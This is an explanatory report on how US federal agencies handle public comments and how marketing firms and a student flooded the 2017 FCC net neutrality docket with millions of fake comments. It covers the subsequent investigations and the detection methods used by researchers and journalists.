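# Enforcement Against Fake Public Comment Campaigns and What It Predicts About AI-Enabled Deception

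## How public comments work and why anyone fakes them

US federal agencies make most of their regulations through a procedure called notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and must answer the significant ones when it issues the final rule. Now that people can comment online, some campaigns file comments in bulk under the names of people who never agreed to them or who do not exist. The largest known case came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and internet service, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and received 22 million comments, most of them fake. State prosecutors spent six years pursuing some of the firms that made the fake comments. Their cases are probably the best evidence of how American law treats large-scale impersonation of the public, and there is new reason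 to study them now that software can write a passable letter in seconds.

### From proposal to final rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency first publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Agencies publish about 3,700 of these notices a year, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The notice opens a comment period, during which any interested party may submit "written data, views, or arguments". The comments go into a docket, the rulemaking's public file. Most agencies keep their dockets on a shared website, Regulations.gov, but the FCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) run their own systems.

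Agency staff log comments as they arrive, sort out the duplicates and post the comments. Subject specialists then read them for content. In the preamble to the final rule, the agency must explain the rule's basis and purpose and respond to every significant comment. Courts have defined a significant comment as one that raises a relevant point and would require a change in the proposal if it were true or if the agency adopted it. The agency does not have to answer each letter separately, and agencies routinely give one reply to thousands of identical letters. The agency must publish the final rule at least thirty days before it takes effect.

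Courts enforce the duty to respond. A judge can set aside a rule as arbitrary or capricious, and courts have reversed agencies for failing to consider or answer a relevant and significant comment. A trade association's lawyer who files forty pages of cost data is therefore writing partly for a future judge, and the agency's lawyers read the filing with that in mind. Ten thousand postcards that raise no new point don't create this legal risk for the agency.

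Agencies can skip the procedure when they find "good cause", for example in a natural disaster or a public health emergency. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covered 128 major rules that agencies issued through such expedited routes between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued between two and ten of these rules a year outside the pandemic years.

### Nobody checks the name

The Administrative Procedure Act does not require commenters to give their names, so it does not require agencies to verify them. In its 2019 study of ten agencies that had received very large numbers of comments, GAO found that their comment forms varied widely. In late 2018, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) form had no name field. The Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division required a first name, a last name and a mailing address.

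Even the stricter forms accepted false information. On every system GAO examined, a commenter could sign as "Anonymous Anonymous", type a single letter into each required box or make up an address, and the comment would still go through. None of the systems could check whether a name was real. Of the 52 rule-writing offices GAO surveyed, 39 reported receiving anonymous comments on at least some of their rules since 2013.

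In 2002, the FCC asked whether its ban on written misrepresentations by the companies it regulates should extend to rulemaking. In March 2003 it decided to keep exempting rulemaking comments, because it feared that disputes over who was telling the truth would discourage people from taking part. That was a defensible choice when a big FCC docket held a few thousand filings.

The FCC later made it easy to file comments in bulk. It let outside software submit comments through a programming interface, without anyone filling in a form. For the 2017 net neutrality docket, it also set up a file-sharing site where commenters could upload comments in batches. The FCC's comment system did not store the sender's internet address with the comment, so officials would have had to match time stamps against a separate server log to link the two. When people complained that a comment in the docket used their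 name without their consent, the FCC told them to file another comment saying so and left the original in the docket.

There is a reasonable case for not requiring commenters to identify themselves. A worker who describes unsafe practices at a plant may have good cause to withhold a name, and the soundness of an argument about a rule's cost doesn't depend on who makes it. Three of the ten agencies had no internal guidance on commenters' identities, and officials there told GAO they had never needed any because identity played no part in how they wrote rules. The one exception at the Bureau of Land Management was for threatening comments, which staff would refer to law enforcement.

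The Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that studies agency procedure, warns in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) that a false name can deceive an agency when the commenter claims firsthand knowledge of a situation. A rancher's letter about grazing permits, for example, loses most of its value if no rancher wrote it. But such comments are a small part of the problem, because the big fake campaigns have used short statements of support or opposition, where the names only add to the number of comments.

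### What a big number is worth

The number of comments carries very little legal weight. Agencies have to consider what comments contain, and the Act has no provision for counting them. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service tells commenters in its *Commenter's Checklist*, taken from Regulations.gov, that the process is not a vote and that one well-supported comment is "often more influential than a thousand form letters".

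Some scholars and advocates think this is a mistake. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* is by a writer who has long argued that agencies should take mass expressions of public preference more seriously. The Administrative Conference's advice covers how to process mass comments, but a footnote leaves open how much weight, if any, an agency should give to the number on each side.

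People outside the agency read comment totals as a poll. When the Office of Management and Budget proposed new rules for federal grants in 2026, many news outlets, including the New York Times, reported 500,000 comments, according to *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (July 2026). The real figure was a little over 164,000, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* by Marcum and Haddad (2026), who had shown that anyone could inflate the site's counter. Reporters treated the number as a measure of public interest, though few could have said what the comments contained.

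Interest groups also use comment totals as evidence of public opinion. In September 2026 a coalition that includes the American Forest & Paper Association and the Envelope Manufacturers Association announced that more than 100,000 Americans had filed comments against an SEC plan to make electronic delivery the default for financial documents. PaperAge's *Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose SEC's Regulation E-Delivery* (2026) shows that the envelope association's president took the volume as proof that Americans trust paper mail. Those comments may all be genuine, but a less scrupulous coalition would have a reason to buy fake ones to raise its total.

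An agency head who expects a fight over a decision already made can also point to a large number of supportive comments as evidence that the public agrees. It is much less clear whether mass comments change what agencies do. The political scientist Judge-Lord, in *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, found that where an agency had already addressed environmental justice in its proposal, rules with more comments were less likely to change, perhaps because the agency had anticipated the scrutiny. Judge-Lord also notes that courts are more likely to uphold policies with high levels of participation. This correlation may exist because agencies take more care over rules they know to be controversial, but someone who wanted a rule to survive a lawsuit could easily see it as a reason to inflate the number of comments.

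Most groups that generate large numbers of comments do so honestly. In *Chapter 2 Public Pressure*, Judge-Lord used text matching, similar to plagiarism detection, to trace millions of comments to the pressure groups that organised them. He found that 100 organisations had mobilised over 80 percent of the comments, and that most of these organisations were public interest groups that lobby in the same coalitions. Far fewer comments came from astroturfing, in which a paid campaign is disguised as spontaneous public opinion. Large numbers of identical letters are therefore weak evidence of fraud, because they usually come from an advocacy group asking the members on its long mailing list to write.

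### How rarely a docket floods

Dockets with more than 100,000 comments get attention because they are so rare. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) analysed the 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov as of early November 2026, which held 19.77 million published comments. The average is about 317 comments per docket, but this is misleading because a small number of dockets hold a very large share of the total. At most 197 dockets, or about 0.3 percent, can have passed 100,000, since that many dockets of that size would account for nearly all the published comments. The true share must be lower, because the other dockets hold comments too.

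Floods of comments are becoming more common. Published comments averaged about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, about 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The growth came from a few dockets that attracted very large, organised responses, not from agencies opening more dockets.

These figures cover only published comments, and agencies differ in what they publish. EPA, for instance, often posts a single copy of a mass mailing along with a tally of the rest. It reported receiving more than 4 million comments on its 2014 proposal to limit greenhouse gases from power plants. Some dockets that drew well over 100,000 comments may therefore look small in the data, and the ceiling of 197 holds only for comments that agencies posted.

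The data don't include the FCC's dockets, where the contrast is starker. The Technology Policy Institute's *Does It Matter if Millions of People Send Comments to the FCC?* reports that only a small number of major FCC rulemakings between 1994 and 2013 drew more than a few thousand comments. The 2010 net neutrality proceeding was an outlier at about 116,000. The next one, which ended in 2015, drew about 2.2 million, not counting replies. The 2017 proceeding drew 22 million, more than the total for all 62,432 rulemaking dockets that Marcum and Paine counted.

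### Three things that people call fake

People tend to use "bots" and "fake comments" for practices that differ in whom they harm and in what a prosecutor could do about them. Even official usage is loose. For example, GAO classed "John Doe", "Mickey Mouse" and the misuse of a living person's details together as false identity information.

A falsely attributed comment is one filed in a real person's name without that person's consent. Its victim is identifiable and may find the comment, object to it and testify about it. The Administrative Conference noted that such comments harm the people whose identities are used and may expose the filers to prosecution under state or federal criminal law.

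A fictitious-identity comment is filed under the name of someone who does not exist. It misleads the agency and the public about how many people hold a view, but nobody's identity has been stolen, so nobody is likely to complain and investigators have to look for patterns across comments. *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (Technology Policy Institute, 2020) examined ten email domains associated with a website that generates fake addresses and found that each appeared in roughly 900,000 comments in the 2017 FCC docket, a uniformity that real commenters would not produce.

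A comment that a machine wrote and a real person read and approved is not fake in the sense used here, which covers only false attribution and fictitious identities. The person exists, holds the view and agreed to send it, much as millions of people have signed form letters drafted by an advocacy group's staff. The Administrative Conference uses a separate term, computer-generated comments, for those whose substance comes from software, and it noted that they may pose a legal problem because the Act invites comments from "interested persons". "Computer-generated" describes only how the text was produced, so such a comment may be falsely attributed, fictitious or legitimate, depending on whose name is on it and whether that person agreed.

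Consent is usually the hardest thing to establish. An agency that receives a well-written letter signed with a plausible name cannot tell from the letter which of the three it has.

### The 2017 net neutrality docket

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The FCC's 2015 rules barred providers from blocking or slowing lawful content, or charging websites for faster delivery. In 2017, under a new chairman, Ajit Pai, the commission proposed to repeal them. The big broadband companies strongly supported repeal, while many web companies and consumer groups strongly opposed it. The commission voted for repeal on 14 December 2017. In 2021 the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, announced that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in the docket were fake, and Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* reports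 fakes on both sides. Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments for repeal, and its marketing firms used real consumers' names without their consent. A 19-year-old college student who supported the rules filed another 7.7 million under invented names, using automated software. Another 1.6 million supporting the rules, also under fake names, came from a source that investigators never identified. The commission repealed the rules even though, by this count, more of the fake comments supported them (9.3 million) than opposed them (8.5 million).

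## How marketing firms manufactured millions of comments

In mid-January 2017, a few days before Donald Trump's inauguration, a small group of senior broadband executives circulated a plan to overturn the FCC's net neutrality rules. They proposed a campaign to show public support for the repeal they expected, according to Shepardson, who covered the New York Attorney General's findings for Reuters. The executives ran the campaign through Broadband for America, whose members Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments* lists as including AT&T, Comcast, Charter, Cox, CenturyLink and the main trade associations for cable, wireless and telephone companies. Three large broadband companies, which the attorney general did not name, supplied most of the money. Together they had more than 65 million American subscribers and a market value of about half a trillion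 dollars, according to MediaPost's *Broadband Industry Financed Phony Comments Against Net Neutrality*.

### What the companies ordered

In a March 2017 email exchange, Broadband for America and its lobbying firm discussed using mass comments, along with press outreach, social media and filings by free-market economists, to give FCC chairman Ajit Pai "volume and intellectual cover". Law & Crime reported that one industry executive, a former FCC chairman, told the group's executive committee that Pai should be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

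The repeal had few genuine supporters. Williams (2021) reports in *Millions of fake comments give a glimpse* that 75 percent of Republicans and 89 percent of Democrats opposed it. Broadband for America said that it supported net neutrality but objected to the legal method behind the 2015 rules, which classed broadband as a utility under Title II of the Communications Act. Some people certainly agreed, but the argument was hard to explain in an advertisement next to a sweepstakes form.

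The funders have said little in their own defence. Broadband for America did not respond to several news organisations, and Cox declined to comment for the Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC*. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and did not find that they had broken New York law. The journalists who first exposed two of the vendors in 2019 did not suggest that Broadband for America had arranged the fake comments, as Next TV's *Cos. Working for ISP-Backed Group Scammed Net Neutrality Docket* noted.

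### Gift cards and ready-made names

To get the comments, the campaign turned to lead generators, marketing firms that clients pay per person for names and contact details. According to Law & Crime, nearly 80 percent of the comments were to come through a method called co-registration, and the rest through ordinary online advertisements. In co-registration, someone visits a website to claim a gift card, enter a sweepstake or order a free sample, and types a name and address into a form displayed next to other advertisers' offers. The broadband industry's appeal to join its campaign against net neutrality was to run beside offers ranging from discounted children's films to free trials of male enhancement products.

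If a person agreed, the lead generator would pass the name and a record of consent to its client for a fee, and someone further up the chain would file the comment. The comment would have been genuine even if the person agreed while claiming a gift card and hadn't thought hard about broadband regulation.

Hardly any of the firms honestly asked people to comment. Williams describes how they instead copied names and addresses that they had bought or collected months or years earlier for unrelated purposes, and passed these people off as volunteers. One firm used data from a breach. The fee structure made this tempting. A firm that asks honestly has to pay for advertising and earns nothing from people who ignore the appeal, while copying a name from an existing list costs almost nothing and earns the same fee. The client receives real names and addresses either way.

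Fluent, a Nasdaq-listed marketing company in New York, was the largest supplier. In its annual report for 2021, Fluent explained that it draws people to its websites mostly with promotional offers and job opportunities, and that they give their names, contact details and permission to see offers from its clients. It had built a large database this way and worked for more than 500 brands, marketers and agencies that year.

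The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, took a harsher view of the same business when it sued Fluent over telemarketing. The FTC (2023) alleged that Fluent ran a "consent farm" whose deceptive advertisements and websites induced nearly one million people a day to hand over personal information. The advertisements offered rewards such as a $1,000 Walmart gift card, and Fluent sold more than 620 million telemarketing leads between January 2018 and December 2019, according to the FTC. The case did not concern public comments, and the period it covers began just after the net neutrality docket closed, but it gives an idea of how many names such a firm has available.

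People who agree to receive marketing offers have not agreed to have comments sent to the FCC in their names. Fluent gave the broadband campaign more than 5 million digital signatures, and investigators attributed about 4.8 million fake comments to the company. They concluded that it "never asked a single person for their consent", Gizmodo reported. Fluent said in a statement that its settlement with New York covered "legacy practices" from before late 2018 and that it had already made most of the changes the state required, but it did not dispute its 2017 conduct in these remarks.

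### From Ralph Reed to LCX

In another branch of the campaign, Ralph Reed, a political strategist prominent on the Christian right, worked for Broadband for America through his firm, Century Strategies. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy*, a 2019 investigation that matched commenters' details against leaked data, traced the subcontracts. Reed brought in Media Bridge, a Virginia political consultancy founded by Shane Cory, a former executive director of the Libertarian Party. Cory then hired LCX Digital, a small advertising agency in southern California, to find the commenters.

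Media Bridge openly marketed itself as expert in overwhelming government agencies with comments. It called its method the "Big Hammer" and told prospective clients that a million dollars would most likely get them more than a million advocates. LCX promised to advertise across the internet and to collect each person's name, contact details and consent.

LCX then reported that more than 1.5 million people had agreed to have comments filed in their names. None of them had, according to the attorney general's findings recounted in BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*. LCX had copied about 1.4 million of the names from records that hackers stole and someone posted online in 2016. Most of the remaining 100,000 or so came from a list LCX had given an intermediary a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding, on whether cable customers could use their own set-top boxes. The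 same intermediary received these names both times and could have discovered the reuse by comparing the files.

Cory uploaded the comments to the FCC in bulk under his Media Bridge email address. The files held 1.9 million entries, or just over 1.5 million after BuzzFeed News removed the duplicates. Some comments used one of a few prewritten statements. Software produced the others by swapping words in a template so that they would look like separate people's opinions. This was in 2017, well before chatbots, and the results were often ungrammatical.

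Reed's lawyer told BuzzFeed News that it would be false and defamatory to suggest that Reed or Century Strategies had knowingly used people's names without permission. The lawyer wrote that the firm had told its vendors to collect each person's name, address, email and phone number, and that the vendors had assured it they checked names and addresses against public databases. Even if that is true, those checks would not have caught LCX, because most of the people in the stolen records were real, and a database can confirm only that a person of that name lives at that address. Testing consent requires contacting a sample of the supposed commenters and asking them.

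Media Bridge's lawyer, the former congressman Bob Barr, also denied fraud. The company argued that it had filed under its own name with contact details, unlike the people who submitted millions of comments from adult websites and foreign accounts. It also argued that most Americans appear in some leaked database, so a high match rate suggests the commenters are real. But BuzzFeed News found no other large uploader whose list overlapped so heavily with a single breach, and the attorney general later also concluded that the names came from that breach. Her finding concerned what LCX did and did not establish how much Media Bridge knew.

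LCX's co-founder John Hilinski did not respond to BuzzFeed News. Another co-founder, Jeff Marder, sued over his share of the profits in 2011. He called LCX "completely fraudulent" and testified that it made its money by buying personal information and falsely claiming that those people had signed up for its clients' offers. Marder had a financial dispute with Hilinski, and the case settled before any court tested his testimony, but his account closely matches what investigators found in the net neutrality campaign six years later.

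### The firms in the middle

Intermediaries take an order from a client, hand the work to other firms and pass the results back. Opt-Intelligence, for example, gave its share of the work to Fluent and another intermediary, which passed it on to companies including React2Media. According to Gizmodo, nine firms took part in the whole campaign.

Ifficient, a marketing company in Denver, could not plausibly say that it had relied on its suppliers, as another intermediary might. It was supposed to use targeted advertising and online incentives to find people who would agree to comment, and it hired other lead generators to help. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado marketing company to pay state after violating consumer privacy rights* (2023), Ifficient knew that two of its vendors had sent it names without the people's knowledge or consent, but it passed the names to its client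 anyway, told the client that everyone had expressly agreed, and collected a fee for each one.

The per-name fee gave Ifficient a reason to keep quiet. If it had rejected the bad names, it would have lost the income from them and had to pay someone to find replacements. The client heard about consent secondhand or thirdhand.

The Colorado office gives the number of fake responses as 840,000 in its headline and 850,000 in the text, and attributes them all to Coloradans, which would be roughly one in seven state residents. Insurance Journal reports that Ifficient supplied more than 840,000 fake responses, without tying them to any state. Ifficient worked on a national campaign, so the Colorado office probably used the national total.

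Investigators attributed these totals to the six firms they eventually named. The figures for LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient count the responses they supplied, and the others count comments.

| Firm | Role in the campaign | Fake responses or comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | Lead generator | About 4.8 million |
| LCX | Lead generator | 1.5 million |
| Lead ID | Lead generator | 1.5 million |
| Ifficient | Intermediary | More than 840,000 |
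| React2Media | Lead generator | About 329,000 |
| Opt-Intelligence | Intermediary | More than 250,000 |

The column adds up to about 9.2 million, more than the 8.5 million fake comments in the whole industry campaign. This is probably due to double counting, since an intermediary's total can include names that a lead generator further down the chain made up. Without the two intermediaries, the total is about 8.1 million, most of it from three companies. Lead ID, a California firm like LCX, made up its 1.5 million responses on its own. Khan (2023), in *3 companies to pay $615,000 in NY attorney general investigation*, reported that LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient did not immediately return messages.

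Signs of fraud appeared shortly after the campaign began and continued for months, including complaints from people who had found comments in their own names. Emails show that Broadband for America's lobbying firm saw and discussed all of these signs, according to the Washington Examiner. Broadband for America knew about some of them, but investigators could not establish whether the firm had told it about the others. Williams quotes the attorney general's office as calling it "troubling" that the organisers had ignored the signs and paid "dubious vendors for volume rather than quality".

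A long chain of subcontractors can also hide a vendor from the client. In early 2017, a nonprofit called Texans for Education Opportunity ran a letter campaign for private school subsidies, and legislators came to suspect the letters were fake. Stacy Hock, who chaired the nonprofit's board, told BuzzFeed News that the group had not known LCX existed until then. It had hired a consulting firm run by Mary Cheney, the former vice president's daughter, and that firm had hired LCX. Cheney said that her organisation spot-checked the data at the time and found nothing unusual, but that a later analysis found abnormalities, which it asked LCX to explain.

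### Forty-nine cents a comment

Broadband for America spent $4.2 million to generate and submit its comments, according to Axios and *New York Attorney General*, an Associated Press report (Arbel, 2021). That is about 49 cents for each of the 8.5 million fake comments.

That average depends on what the money covered. Most coverage treats $4.2 million as the cost of all 8.5 million comments, so 49 cents is the best estimate, though it leaves out the press work, social media and economists' filings that the industry planned to run alongside the comments. The campaign also sent more than half a million fake letters to Congress, including 360,000 from Fluent. If the $4.2 million paid for those too, each message cost about 47 cents. Gizmodo describes the sum as going to three firms, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, which together accounted for about 5.4 million comments. That would put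 the cost at about 78 cents a comment.

The firms at the bottom of the chain presumably received less, because intermediaries would have kept a share. Even 49 cents is about half of Media Bridge's advertised price, which worked out to a dollar or a little less per supporter.

The funders might defend the price by saying they thought they were paying for real people. The lead generators had large databases and constant website traffic, so perhaps 49 cents could have bought a genuine signature from someone already filling in a form. But the price had to cover advertising, the vendor's profit and the intermediaries' fees, and most people opposed the policy the appeal supported.

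### One student and 7.7 million invented people

The largest single batch on the other side, the 7.7 million comments in invented names, cost far less. Investigators did not name the 19-year-old who filed them, a computer science student in California. According to MediaPost, the made-up names and addresses probably came from FakeNameGenerator.com, which produces them on request.

In 2019, BuzzFeed News had described nearly 8 million identical one-sentence comments supporting the rules, almost certainly the student's work. The comments used email addresses from a similar site, FakeMailGenerator.com, and many gave street and city combinations that don't exist.

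The 7.7 million figure is consistent across the coverage except in Gizmodo, which attributed all 9.3 million fictitious-identity comments on that side to the student, including the 1.6 million of unknown origin. Arbel reports that many of those 1.6 million gave mailing addresses outside the United States.

One student with a script came within a million comments of an industry campaign that cost $4.2 million and involved nine firms. This was possible because the FCC had "few, if any, measures" to stop automated filing in 2017, according to investigators quoted in Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments*. The industry's money mostly bought real identities. Using these risks complaints, but they are more convincing than invented ones because a reporter who looks up a commenter's address will find that the person lives there.

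### The same firms' other campaigns

The three firms that settled with New York in 2021, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, had worked on more than 100 advocacy campaigns besides net neutrality, and had likewise promised to obtain people's consent for those. Insurance Journal reported that investigators found fraud in nearly all of the lead generators' other campaigns. The fraud produced more than 1 million fake comments in other rulemakings and more than 3.5 million fake digital signatures on letters and petitions to federal and state legislators and officials.

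LCX may have supplied most of those comments. Across four campaigns in 2017 and 2018, it fabricated the responses behind approximately 900,000 comments to the EPA and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the Interior Department agency that leases offshore areas for energy production. Lead ID fabricated more than half a million responses between 2017 and 2019 for campaigns aimed at various federal and state agencies and officials.

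Some of the people involved had been running comment campaigns for years. Cory claimed credit for "20 or 30" of them, including what he called record-setting submissions to the Internal Revenue Service, EPA and two Interior Department bureaus. His claim doesn't show how he got the names. He also says he helped American Commitment, a conservative nonprofit, gather nearly 800,000 submissions against net neutrality in 2014.

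BuzzFeed News found a comment in that docket under the name of Mark Dayton, then governor of Minnesota, who said through a spokesperson that he had not known about it. Another comment, in American Commitment's wording, was under the name of Annie Reeves, whose daughter said Reeves barely knew her way around the web. Reeves's name appeared again in the set-top box proceeding in 2016 and, more than a year after she died, in the net neutrality docket in 2017. American Commitment's founder, Phil Kerpen, said the group was proud of its record of "success and integrity" and dismissed the allegations as a rehashed smear.

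Forged letters to officials are older than any of these companies. *Millions of fake commenters asked the FCC to end net neutrality* (Walker, 2021) argues that the 2017 campaign was larger than earlier ones but no different in kind. In 2009, a public affairs firm working for a pro-coal group sent forged letters against climate legislation in the names of local leaders of the NAACP civil rights organisation and of women's and veterans' groups. Walker also cites ProPublica's 2014 reporting that Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, had submitted fraudulent letters from supposed rabbis and civil rights activists against a government plan to simplify tax filing.

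Walker is right that the aim was the same, but the older forgers had to choose organisations whose views would carry weight and write a suitable letter for each, which limited how many they could send. The lead generators only needed names, and they already had millions. They could also sell the same service to any client on any issue. In February 2018, for instance, South Carolina legislators received a flood of emails about the sale of a power company but could not find a constituent who had sent one. The Consumer Energy Alliance, an industry group, had solicited the emails, and a source told BuzzFeed News that the group had hired Media Bridge, which had again enlisted LCX. The alliance reviewed its vendors' data, found discrepancies and said it would stop soliciting comments in this way until there were enough safeguards.

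## How the fakes were noticed and traced

People who found their own names on the fakes were the first to notice them. The FCC publishes comments with the commenter's name and address, so anyone could search the docket. BuzzFeed News later recounted that almost as soon as the docket opened in spring 2017, reporters at ZDNet, Gizmodo and The Verge found people who said they had not submitted the comments against net neutrality filed under their names.

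Some complaints came from relatives of the dead. One person told the New York Attorney General's office that someone had used their late husband's name. Another had found a comment in the name of their mother, who had died several years earlier. A comment opposing net neutrality appeared in the name of Sarah Reeves's dead mother, Annie. Reeves also found a comment in her own name supporting repeal, which she strongly opposed.

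In Sharpsburg, Georgia, a town of fewer than 400 people, about a quarter of the residents appeared to have commented to the FCC, and 37 of the comments used identical words about Google and George Soros. In late 2017, a resident named James Harvey went door to door and spoke to about ten of the supposed commenters, none of whom had sent anything. Another man's obituary had appeared more than a year before his comment. The same text appeared under more than 300,000 names nationwide, according to Gizmodo's *Fake FCC Comments Linked to Ex-Trump Campaign Director's Org*.

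Conversations like Harvey's could show whether a particular comment was false, but not how many of the other 22 million were. Vendors could also blame false comments on the people submitting them. Media Bridge told BuzzFeed News that every campaign picks up some politicians, Star Wars characters and dead people because it relies on whatever individuals type in. To rule out that explanation, investigators needed patterns that ordinary mistakes and jokes could not produce.

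### Odd hours and throwaway addresses

*Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*, a Pew Research Center study (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017), examined the 21.7 million comments that the FCC had received online by the end of August 2017. It found that 57 percent used either a disposable email address or one that appeared on at least one other comment. Nearly 17,000 commenters gave their name as "Net Neutrality". The FCC's form was supposed to check email addresses, but only 3 percent of comments had definitely gone through the check.

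Researchers also looked at the time stamps. On nine occasions the FCC logged more than 75,000 comments in a single second, and the largest batch, at 2:57:15 p.m. on 19 July, held 475,482. Such batches are suspicious but don't prove fraud. Almost all the comments in the largest one were versions of a text from battleforthenet.com, a campaign site for keeping the net neutrality rules, and the FCC had invited groups to submit comments in bulk. A group that gathered signatures honestly for weeks and then sent them in one file would produce the same pattern.

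Signing times are more revealing than upload times. BuzzFeed News obtained signing data for the letters LCX had supplied to the Texas campaign for private school subsidies. According to the data, Texans were as likely to sign at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m., and all eleven signers listed in the town of Keene had used internet addresses belonging to Major League Baseball's media company in New York. LCX had said the letters came from people who responded to its digital advertisements.

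### One template, 1.3 million letters

In November 2017 HackerNoon published *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked*, data scientist Jeff Kao's analysis of the comments' wording. Kao disclosed that he had been a summer law clerk in 2010 for Mignon Clyburn, an FCC commissioner who championed the net neutrality rules. He also published his data and code so that others could repeat the work.

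Kao began with exact copies. Counting each distinct text once reduced the 22 million comments to 2,955,182. Many of these still differed from each other by only a few characters, and some campaigns had deliberately varied their wording, so he then grouped the comments by meaning, a technique called clustering. Suppose a town proposes to close its swimming pool and receives these letters:

- "I urge the council to save the public pool."
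- "I ask the city to keep the swimming baths."
- "I want the council to protect the town pool."
- "My son has asthma and this is the only sport he can manage."

A program that looks for copies finds no match among the four letters. Kao's method replaces each word with a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, as "save" and "protect" do, or "pool" and "baths". Averaging the lists for all the words in a letter gives the letter a position, like a point on a map. The three letters to the council are close together, and the one about asthma is farther away. A clustering program then finds the groups of letters that are close together.

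Landing close together proves little by itself, because people who agree often write similar things. But the three letters also fit one pattern, with a choice of three opening verbs, two names for the authority, three more verbs and three names for the pool, which together make 54 different letters. Kao found the same kind of structure in his largest group of comments for repeal. Quartz's *A spambot made over a million anti-net neutrality comments to the FCC* quotes comments asking the FCC to "overturn Obama's order to control the Internet", "rescind The Obama/Wheeler plan to control the web" and "undo Tom Wheeler's plan to control the Internet". Kao wrote a search pattern that listed the options for each slot, and it matched 1.3 million comments, hardly any two of them identical.

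After removing duplicates and all the groups he could identify, Kao had fewer than 800,000 comments left that people seemed to have written themselves. He read a random sample of 1,000 and found three that clearly supported repeal, which implies that about 99.7 percent did not. The number of unique comments depends on how different two texts have to be to be counted separately. The data company Gravwell found 3,863,929, according to the Benton Institute's *More Than 80% Of All Net Neutrality Comments Were Sent By Bots*, and Pew's 6 percent works out at about 1.3 million. Gravwell still found that over 95 percent of the comments it considered organic supported the rules, so the main result doesn't depend on Kao's choices.

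Clustering can show that a million letters came from one template, but not whether a million people agreed to sign them. An advocacy group could use a computer to vary its form letter and still ask every member for permission. Kao thought fraud was the simplest explanation and said the timing and email addresses needed more investigation.

### A list that matched a data breach

BuzzFeed News obtained the files that organisations had uploaded in bulk and ran large samples of the email addresses through Have I Been Pwned, a website that shows whether an address has appeared in a known data breach. In one group of 1.9 million comments, all from Media Bridge's account, 94 percent of the addresses had appeared in the same breach. The breached data had belonged to Modern Business Solutions, a data management company in Austin, Texas, that had left its servers unprotected. Jeremy Singer-Vine, the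 data editor who ran the check, told the Center for Public Integrity that the 1.3 million comments Kao had identified from their wording made up a huge part of this group.

Media Bridge argued that its high match rate was normal. If so, other uploaders' large lists should have matched about as well, but none overlapped with the Modern Business Solutions data by more than 50 percent, and none matched any other breach as closely as Media Bridge's comments matched that one.

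In a spot check of 100 random Media Bridge comments, the names and addresses were also formatted much as they were in the stolen records, including one street address with underscores instead of spaces. Luke Skywalker of Marietta, Georgia, appeared in both the comments and the stolen records, as did Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator who says he never wrote the comment in his name. A prankster signing a genuine petition as Luke Skywalker would be unlikely to give the same small-town address that appeared in the breach.

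Almost all of the remaining 6 percent were the names reused from the set-top box proceeding. Of about 100,000 people who had supposedly commented there in 2016, 99.9 percent appeared a year later, with the same addresses, in Media Bridge's net neutrality files. Only about 100 were missing, though deaths alone would normally remove several hundred names from a list of that size in a year.

### Who uploaded the files

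The bulk files were public because freelance journalist Jason Prechtel sued the FCC for them under the Freedom of Information Act. They hold nearly 3.4 million rows, about 15 percent of the docket. The FCC later paid $43,077.80 towards his legal costs without admitting fault, according to Next TV's *FCC Settles Net Neutrality Docket Suit*.

Each file came with its uploader's email address. Most groups, including Media Bridge, used an address that identified them. The Sharpsburg comments came from a disposable account with an anonymous email service, and some of its file names contained the letters "FOI". Gizmodo found the text of the comments on a deleted page of a group called Free Our Internet. Two hours after the anonymous account's last upload, an ordinary Apple account began uploading files whose names had the same unusual pattern of initials, dates and numbers. The Apple account had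 also uploaded "FOI" files.

A file name is only a lead, and Gizmodo called the link between the accounts unconfirmed. New York subpoenaed Free Our Internet, but the group is not among the six firms the state eventually named. Its director did not respond to Gizmodo. The records also covered only people who used the bulk upload site. For everyone else, the best evidence of where comments came from was in the FCC's server logs.

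### The logs the FCC kept back

Every computer that sends a comment also transmits its internet address and some details of its operating system and browser. The FCC had this information in its log, and it could have shown whether thousands of supposed individuals were using one machine. It could also have helped show where the comments with Russian email addresses came from. There were about 450,000 of these, according to MediaPost's *FCC Drops Appeal, Will Provide Data About Net Neutrality Commenters*, and Jessica Rosenworcel, a Democratic commissioner, described them as coming from Russian sources. But commenters typed in their own email addresses, and the FCC rarely checked them, so a Russian address was poor evidence that the sender was in Russia.

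Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, first asked the FCC for records in June 2017. He asked nine times in five months and got no "substantive response", the Washington Examiner reported. He made the dispute public in November. On 7 December, a week before the vote to repeal net neutrality rules, the FCC told him it would not help his investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Won't Help New York State's Net Neutrality Probe* (2017).

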